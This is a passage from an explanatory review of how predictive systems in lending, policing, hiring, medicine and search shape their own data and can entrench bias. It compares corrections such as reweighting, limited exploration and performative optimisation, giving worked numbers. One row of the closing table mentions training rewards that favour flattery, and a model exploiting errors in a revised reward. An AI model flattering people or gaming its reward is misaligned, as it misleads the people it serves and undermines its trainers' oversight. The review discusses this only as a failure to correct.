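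To use the formula, the lender must first estimate how its data change when the model changes. Gao and colleagues describe this with the *distributional score*, which is how much the logarithm of each possible record's probability changes when the model's parameters change slightly. When the score is unknown, they deploy slightly altered copies of the model alongside the main one and compare the data each produces. If the alterations are too small, chance differences hide the effect, and if they are too large, the comparison no longer measures how the data respond near the current model.

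The test of the method used a simulated lender whose higher interest rates drove away low-risk borrowers. The table shows how often each of three kinds of interval, all meant to contain the performatively stable model 95% of the time, actually did.

| Errors included in the interval | Mild feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First retraining only, with no further rounds | 82.0% | 4.4% |
| Latest round only, after repeated retraining | 95.2% | 92.1% |
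| All rounds, after repeated retraining | 95.2% | 96.6% |

The full method's intervals contain the target more than 95% of the time, partly because they are widened to allow for the remaining distance to the stable model. When the target was instead the current round's model and feedback was strong, the interval based on the latest round contained it 88.8% of the time, and the full method's interval did so 94.7% of the time.

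Two further experiments, one on support for students and one on choosing between a language model's fast and slow modes, resembled the mild case. The main mistake was to treat the first retrained model as the final one, and including inherited errors made little difference. When the score is unknown, the method needs an altered copy for every adjustable number, so it would be hard to apply to a large neural network. The models in these experiments had at most five such numbers. The method also assumes that the data respond to the model in the same way in every round.

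A stable model can still be unfair. The estimate of g would therefore be more useful for detecting bias than a precise interval, because it would show how strongly the lender's own predictions were raising a group's predicted risk.

### Simulating the long run

Before launch, developers have no successive models to compare. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) offers a simulation tool for this stage. A developer specifies the design choices, a measure of unfairness and a range of assumptions about how people will respond. The tool simulates each combination many times, with random variation, then fits a regression to find which choices and assumptions affect unfairness most.

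She and her colleagues tried it on three systems. For lending, they simulated 768 combinations, and in about 45% of them the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants grew by more than 5% on average. The lender's objective explained 77% of the variation. In a system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction, the average gap between men's and women's scores grew from 0.25% to 2.86%, and the type of machine-learning model explained 97% of the variation. In predictive policing, a measure of uneven patrols across districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The most important factor was the share of crimes police discovered outside the predicted hot spots, and unfairness grew less when that share was higher.

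In the lending result, unfairness grew less when the lender maximised profit than when it followed equal opportunity, but the regression used the largest *increase* in the approval gap since the start. On that measure, a lender with a constant gap of 40 points scores zero, while one whose gap grows from 5 points to 15 scores 10. A profit-maximising lender may look fairer simply because its gap is wide from the beginning.

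The rankings also depend on the ranges that the developer enters. The researchers let the discovery rate outside hot spots vary from 20% to 50%, and a narrower range would have made that rate look less important. They did not test the simulations against real systems, which they consider extremely difficult and ethically questionable. They report that the results agree with earlier work, including the urn model of policing by Ensign and colleagues, but they based their simulated environments partly on that same work, so the agreement is weak support for the simulations. The tool is more useful for showing a developer which assumptions to check than for forecasting how unfair a system will become.

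### How far can a platform move its users?

Outsiders have fewer options, because they usually can't randomise a platform's decisions. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that they also lack information about its algorithms, its training data and the experiments it runs itself. But they may be able to measure how strongly its users respond to it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as

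**P = the maximum, over actions f, of the average over users u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]**

Here z(u) is a user's current data, such as hours spent watching each kind of video, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and E is the expected value. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. Measuring that effect doesn't require knowing the firm's goals or how its algorithm works.

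Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can't get a much lower error by steering people than by learning from existing data. In their theoretical market, performative power is greatest when a monopoly can tailor its decisions to each person, and it can fall to zero when two firms offer interchangeable services. It doesn't measure bias directly, since a platform could move all its users in a harmless direction. Low performative power limits how much bias can arise through users' reactions, but not through selective labels.

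In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) estimated how much the order of web search results affects what people click. They built a browser extension that rearranged the results at random before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used it and made 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to Google's original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places reduced its share to about 16%.

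The effect was larger when the page also had advertisements or shopping boxes. The first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with them, compared with a page without them. This estimate covers only searches where a shopping box normally appeared, which produced 3.2% of the clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use it to illustrate how much traffic Google could redirect from another website. If 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results, and rearrangement removes about 53% of their clicks, the site loses roughly 30% of its traffic.

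Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine had learned only from raw clicks, those clicks would therefore have supported almost any order it tried. Google's order was still informative, because its first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when they were placed there. The effect of position could be separated from the effect of the result itself only because the extension swapped results at random.

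The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to the public. They also assumed that a rearranged page doesn't change how someone behaves in later searches. They kept the changes small to make this more plausible, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them. By contrast, in the European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. The extension never altered Google's algorithm, so the experiment measured how people respond to a ranking but not how the ranking would change after the algorithm learned from their clicks.

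## What corrects the bias, and at what cost?

An organisation that knows how its system distorts the data can change the data, the decisions, the training objective, or the way people respond. Changing the data is usually the least disruptive option, because it affects nobody until the next model goes into use.

### Reweighting the records

Inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to observations that were less likely to be recorded, can correct for uneven patrols but makes the estimates less precise. Suppose patrols would find 10 incidents per 100 days in either of two areas, and the police spend 900 patrol days in the first area and 100 in the second. They record 90 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Dividing each count by the area's share of patrol days gives 100 for both areas (90/0.9 and 10/0.1).

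The second figure is about three times as uncertain as the first. A count of independent incidents typically varies by about its square root, which is 9.5 for the first area and 3.2 for the second. The division increases these to 10.5 and 32. Limiting the second area's weight to 5 would halve its uncertainty but reduce its estimate to 50. Weighting cannot correct the estimate for an area that the police never visit.

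The method also fails if the police decide when to visit based on something that isn't in the records. If they went to the second area only on nights when crime was twice as high, they would find 20 incidents there, and the corrected figure would be 200.

*Doubly robust* estimates add a second safeguard, a model that predicts what the records are missing. Suppose the model predicts 80 incidents per 1,000 days in the second area, or 8 in the 100 days patrolled. The patrols found 10, two more than predicted. Dividing those two by 0.1 gives 20, and adding this to the predicted 80 gives 100. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the model's predictions are right, but not necessarily if both are wrong.

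A cruder approach is to assume what the missing outcomes would have been. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, note that developers of hiring tools often treat everyone who didn't get an interview as someone the firm would not have hired. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) warns lenders against assuming that everyone they refused would have defaulted, because this would especially harm marginalised groups. In the CommBank data used by *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, the bank funded 44.9% of applications, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. If the bank counted every other application as a default, its data would show a default rate of 56%. The study instead estimates the missing outcomes from funded applicants with similar features, which is more sensible but still assumes that funded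 and unfunded applicants don't differ in unrecorded ways.

### Exploration in hiring

Exploration produces the missing outcomes instead of estimating them. Li and colleagues studied how this might work at a large American company, using 88,666 applications from between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters interviewed about 5% of applicants, and about 10% of those interviews led to a hire.

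The researchers trained two algorithms on the interviews from 2016 and 2017. Each then chose whom to interview from later applicants, selecting as many as the recruiters had, and retrained after every 100 applications. The conventional algorithm picked the people with the highest predicted chance of a hire. The exploring one used

**score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × bonus for unfamiliarity**

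The bonus is larger for people whose features are rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and gets 4 points for unfamiliarity, while another has 15% and gets 12. The second scores higher, 27 to 24, and gets the interview. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm collects data on similar people, and if they do no better than predicted, it stops ranking them above applicants with higher predicted chances.

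| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

On these estimates, 100 hires would take 1,000 interviews if recruiters chose the candidates, about 313 with the conventional algorithm and about 370 with the exploring one. Exploration would therefore require about 57 more interviews per 100 hires, although the difference between the algorithms was not statistically significant.

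The exploring algorithm had no diversity target. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and the estimated hiring rate dropped only slightly. A conventional algorithm with a quota did much worse, with only about 10% of its interviews leading to a hire. Li and colleagues think this happened because the quota required about one Black or Hispanic choice in each batch, however strong that batch's applicants were.

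Neither algorithm ran live, and hiring outcomes existed only for people the recruiters had interviewed, so the estimates in the table rely on inverse probability weighting. The company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which made it possible to check whether recruiters chose people for reasons that weren't recorded. Applicants picked by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters weren't spotting talent that the data missed.

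A comparison that depends less on this assumption showed a smaller benefit. It covered borderline applicants, who got an interview only if they happened to have a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those the exploring algorithm rated above the median and 6.3% of the rest, a difference well within the margin of error. The results for borderline applicants may differ from those for the algorithm's top choices, but they make the near-tripling of the hiring rate less certain.

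There was also little sign that the algorithm learned from exploration in 16 months. It could learn only from applicants whom both it and the recruiters had chosen, which would have slowed its learning. In a simulation where Black applicants' success rate rose steadily, it detected the change much sooner than the conventional algorithm did. The real applications therefore provide evidence that exploration can broaden who gets interviews with a modest trade-off, but the evidence that it corrects mistaken estimates comes from simulation. A hire also reflects the interviewers' judgement, including any bias.

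### Who bears the cost of exploration?

When an employer explores, it mostly uses its own staff's time, but in lending a failed experiment also hurts the borrower. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender one unit and a default costs it three, so that it breaks even at a 75% repayment rate, as in the trial-loan example. If it makes fifty loans to people who repay 70% of the time, it loses 10 units on average and 15 people default. If they repay 40% of the time, it loses 70 units and 30 people default.

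*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) therefore limits both how often a lender explores and how far below its usual cut-off it lends. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a loan raised a borrower's expected credit score only if the chance of repayment was above two-thirds. Setting the lower limit at that point would help protect borrowers as well as the lender, if the predictions weren't too far off. If the people predicted to repay 70% of the time actually repay 80%, the same fifty loans earn the lender 10 units and reveal a group of good customers. But rival lenders may learn from those repayments too, so each lender has an incentive to let others explore.

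A lender can also pay for more information before it decides, as *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2019) proposes. Suppose a group repays 70% of the time, and checking bank statements would split it into equal halves that repay 90% and 50% of the time. Lending only to the better half earns 0.3 units per applicant checked, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less. The lender doesn't have to make risky loans as trials, but it needs some earlier evidence of how the check's results relate to repayment.

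In medicine, correcting the bias by withholding treatment at random can harm patients. At the hospital with the kidney alarm, treatment cut a 40% risk to 20%, so withholding it from 100 randomly chosen patients would cause about 20 extra cases of kidney failure. A randomised trial is much easier to justify when doctors don't know whether a treatment works, and it may even help the participants. If the radiotherapy clinic had treated a random half of its 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, instead of none, 30 of them, rather than 20, would have survived six months.

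Moving police patrols to randomly chosen places removes them from places where they may prevent crime. Jabri estimated that patrols reduced serious incidents by about three per 1,000 boxes per shift, so moving 5% of them would allow about 0.15 more incidents, minus any the moved patrols prevented elsewhere. The greater harm may be to residents of the randomly chosen places, if officers stop and search people there. A crime survey could provide some of the same information without this harm.

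### Anticipating the model's influence

Unlike ordinary retraining, *performative optimisation* accounts for how changing the model will change the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) made an early case for it in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, arguing that stable models can be far from optimal.

In the earlier example with two types of case, the stable model predicted 75% for type A and the optimal one predicted 83%. A small change to the model affects its error directly, by changing its predictions, and indirectly, by changing the data. At the stable model the direct effect is zero, which is why retraining stops there. But the indirect effect is −0.1 per unit, so raising the prediction by one percentage point would reduce the error by about 0.001. At the optimal model the two effects are +0.133 and −0.133, which cancel out.

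Most methods estimate the indirect effect by assuming a particular form for people's response, such as a straight line. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need this assumption. It works out the direct effect from current data. For the indirect effect, it deploys slightly altered copies of the model, one for each adjustable number, and measures the original model's error on the data that each copy produces. It then predicts how much a small change to the model will reduce the error and deploys the changed model to check. If the reduction is close enough to the prediction, the method keeps the change and may try a larger one next time. Otherwise it returns to the old model and tries a smaller change.

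In the example, an altered copy that predicts 76% instead of 75% would change the original model's error from 0.1875 to 0.1865. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 735,000 cases under each version. A copy that predicts 85% would require only about 7,350 under each, but it would subject people to a very different model. Du and colleagues acknowledge that trial versions can affect people even if the method later rejects them.

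In tests on credit and income data with simulated responses, the new method did best when two groups responded in opposite directions, while one of the other methods ended up worse than where it began. When everyone responded in the same simple way, methods that assumed such a response could do better than the new one with the same amount of data. The two-group result matters for bias because groups often differ in how they respond, as in the lending example. However, the new method requires smooth responses, which cut-offs can prevent, and it looks for a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the point with the lowest error overall.

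The number of deployments may be a tighter limit than the amount of data. Farina and Perdomo observe that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their September 2026 method finds a stable random mixture of models with far fewer deployments than earlier methods. Each tenfold gain in precision adds a roughly fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying them. They prove this is close to the minimum for high precision. If feedback is weak enough, averaging the mixture gives a single stable model.

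However, a stable model can still be unfair, like the two-group lender's. Farina and Perdomo note that all known methods for finding optimal models rely on significant assumptions about how people respond. If the world also changes for other reasons, the optimal model changes too, and Lee and Zrnic show that the more it changes, the harder it is to track.

Changing the world through predictions can also make learning from it less reliable. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves this trade-off. In the worst case, an app's existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the users' data wrongly appear to confirm the model.

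### Does this steer people?

A system that accounts for its influence on people can lower its error by making them easier to predict. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) acknowledges that the behaviour that makes people easy to classify may not be what benefits them most. For example, with the borrowers who had few savings, a lender concerned only with error had no reason to prefer a 20% default rate to an 80% one.

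The same paper replies that a model can also change the data in ways that benefit both the developer and the people concerned, and recommends studying the data that an optimal model would produce. Studying that data would reveal the problem but not solve it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) gives a stronger reply, that the objective can reward good outcomes as well as accuracy. If the lender adds a penalty of just 0.01 per default, the total of error and penalty is 0.202 at the 20% default rate and 0.208 at the 80% rate, so the system chooses the 20% rate. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and the 2022 paper notes that decision-makers may want different objectives.

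A model still influences people when its developers refuse to anticipate that influence. Under ordinary retraining, the same borrowers reached a 50% default rate, though no one intended it. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that acknowledging how predictions affect people could help organisations direct those effects towards better social outcomes. The objection is therefore strong against systems that optimise accuracy alone, but weaker if the objective includes what happens to the people affected. It matters most for firms with a lot of what Hardt and colleagues call performative power.

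### Fairness over the long run

A fairness rule applied one round at a time can preserve a gap that the system created. The two-group lender ended up with accurate predictions of 25% and 50%. If it instead charged the second group as if its risk were 8.3%, that group's default rate would fall to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.083 = 25%, the same as the first group's. But an auditor who required accurate predictions for each group would find the lender underestimating the second group's risk by 17 points, and correcting this would push the group's default rate back towards 50%.

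If charges are meant to cover predicted losses, the lower charge leaves the lender short by about a sixth of the cost of a default for every borrower in the second group, but 25 fewer people in every 100 default. The lender also has to know each group's feedback strength to find the right charge.

It also matters whether the objective counts only the eventual result or everything along the way, because people who default in the first year gain little from a system that becomes fair in the fifth. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* suggests minimising the total loss over the whole period as an alternative.

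### Changing how people respond

Sometimes it is simpler to weaken the feedback than to adjust the model. If payment holidays reduced the second group's feedback strength from 0.6 to 0.2, both groups would settle at a 25% default rate under ordinary retraining. The lender would pay for the payment holidays, but it wouldn't have to misstate anyone's risk.

Users can also take collective action, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss, by coordinating the data they give an algorithm to influence it. Suppose a video would get one minute of viewing on its merits, plus 0.6 minutes for each minute predicted. The prediction settles at 2.5 minutes. If 30% of viewers agree to ignore recommendations, the 0.6 falls to 0.42 and the prediction settles at 1.7 minutes. Collective action depends on enough people taking part, and an organised group could equally use it to push the system towards its own interests.

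### What has been tested on recommenders

Researchers have run more live tests of remedies on recommenders than on other AI systems, but few of those tests measured fairness. Stoecker and colleagues reviewed 347 papers and found 24, published between 2019 and 2025, that tested a remedy while the model kept learning from its own effects. Of these, 22 concerned recommenders. Twelve used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. The two papers on other systems used only simulations.

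The ten live tests covered remedies including reweighting, deliberate exploration and corrections for an item's position on the page. Seven reported only performance, such as how often people clicked. More clicks might mean that a remedy had uncovered good items the system used to neglect, or just that the feed had become more compelling. Industry researchers contributed to 17 of the 24 papers, which may help explain the focus on performance. Remedies for gender imbalance in music recommendations had been tested only in simulations.

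Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed after repeated retraining, which is why testing over several rounds matters. They also cite a survey of research on popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies tested remedies without updating the model. They point out that a feedback loop can be useful when it brings a good item to more people, so a remedy that suppresses everything popular would penalise items that are popular because they are good as well as those that were lucky.

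### Matching remedies to causes

The table includes remedies from earlier sections, such as regularisation, fresh human data and changes to training rewards.

| Cause of bias | Remedy | Data needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols record crime only where they go | Inverse probability weighting | Each area's chance of a patrol | Some areas have no chance of a visit |
| Lenders and employers see outcomes only for people they accept | Limited exploration | Outcomes for some people they would normally reject | Too few trials, or too much harm to the people in them |
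| Treatment changes the outcome a hospital records | Predict the risk without treatment | Treatment records, ideally from a randomised trial | Unrecorded reasons for treating some patients |
| Groups respond differently to predictions | An objective that includes long-run outcomes | Each group's feedback strength | Wrong estimates of the response, or steering |
| Retraining diverges | Regularisation | Enough rounds to choose the penalty | Predictions end up too small |
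| A recommender learns only from what it shows | Random exposure and reweighting | Records of what each user saw, and its chance of appearing | Worse recommendations during the trial |
| Badly served users leave | More weight on their errors | Errors for each user, and who left | The rule equalises something that doesn't make people leave |
| Generative models train on model output | Fresh human data and resampling | Material known to come from people | Human data carry inherited bias |
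| Training rewards favour flattery or guessing | Changes to the rewards | Ratings or tests that separate accuracy from appeal | The model exploits errors in the new reward |
| A strict cut-off magnifies small gaps | A longer shortlist | Selection rates by group | Reviewers still follow the scores |
| Many firms share one model | Separately developed models | Decisions about the same people at several firms | Separate models make the same mistakes |
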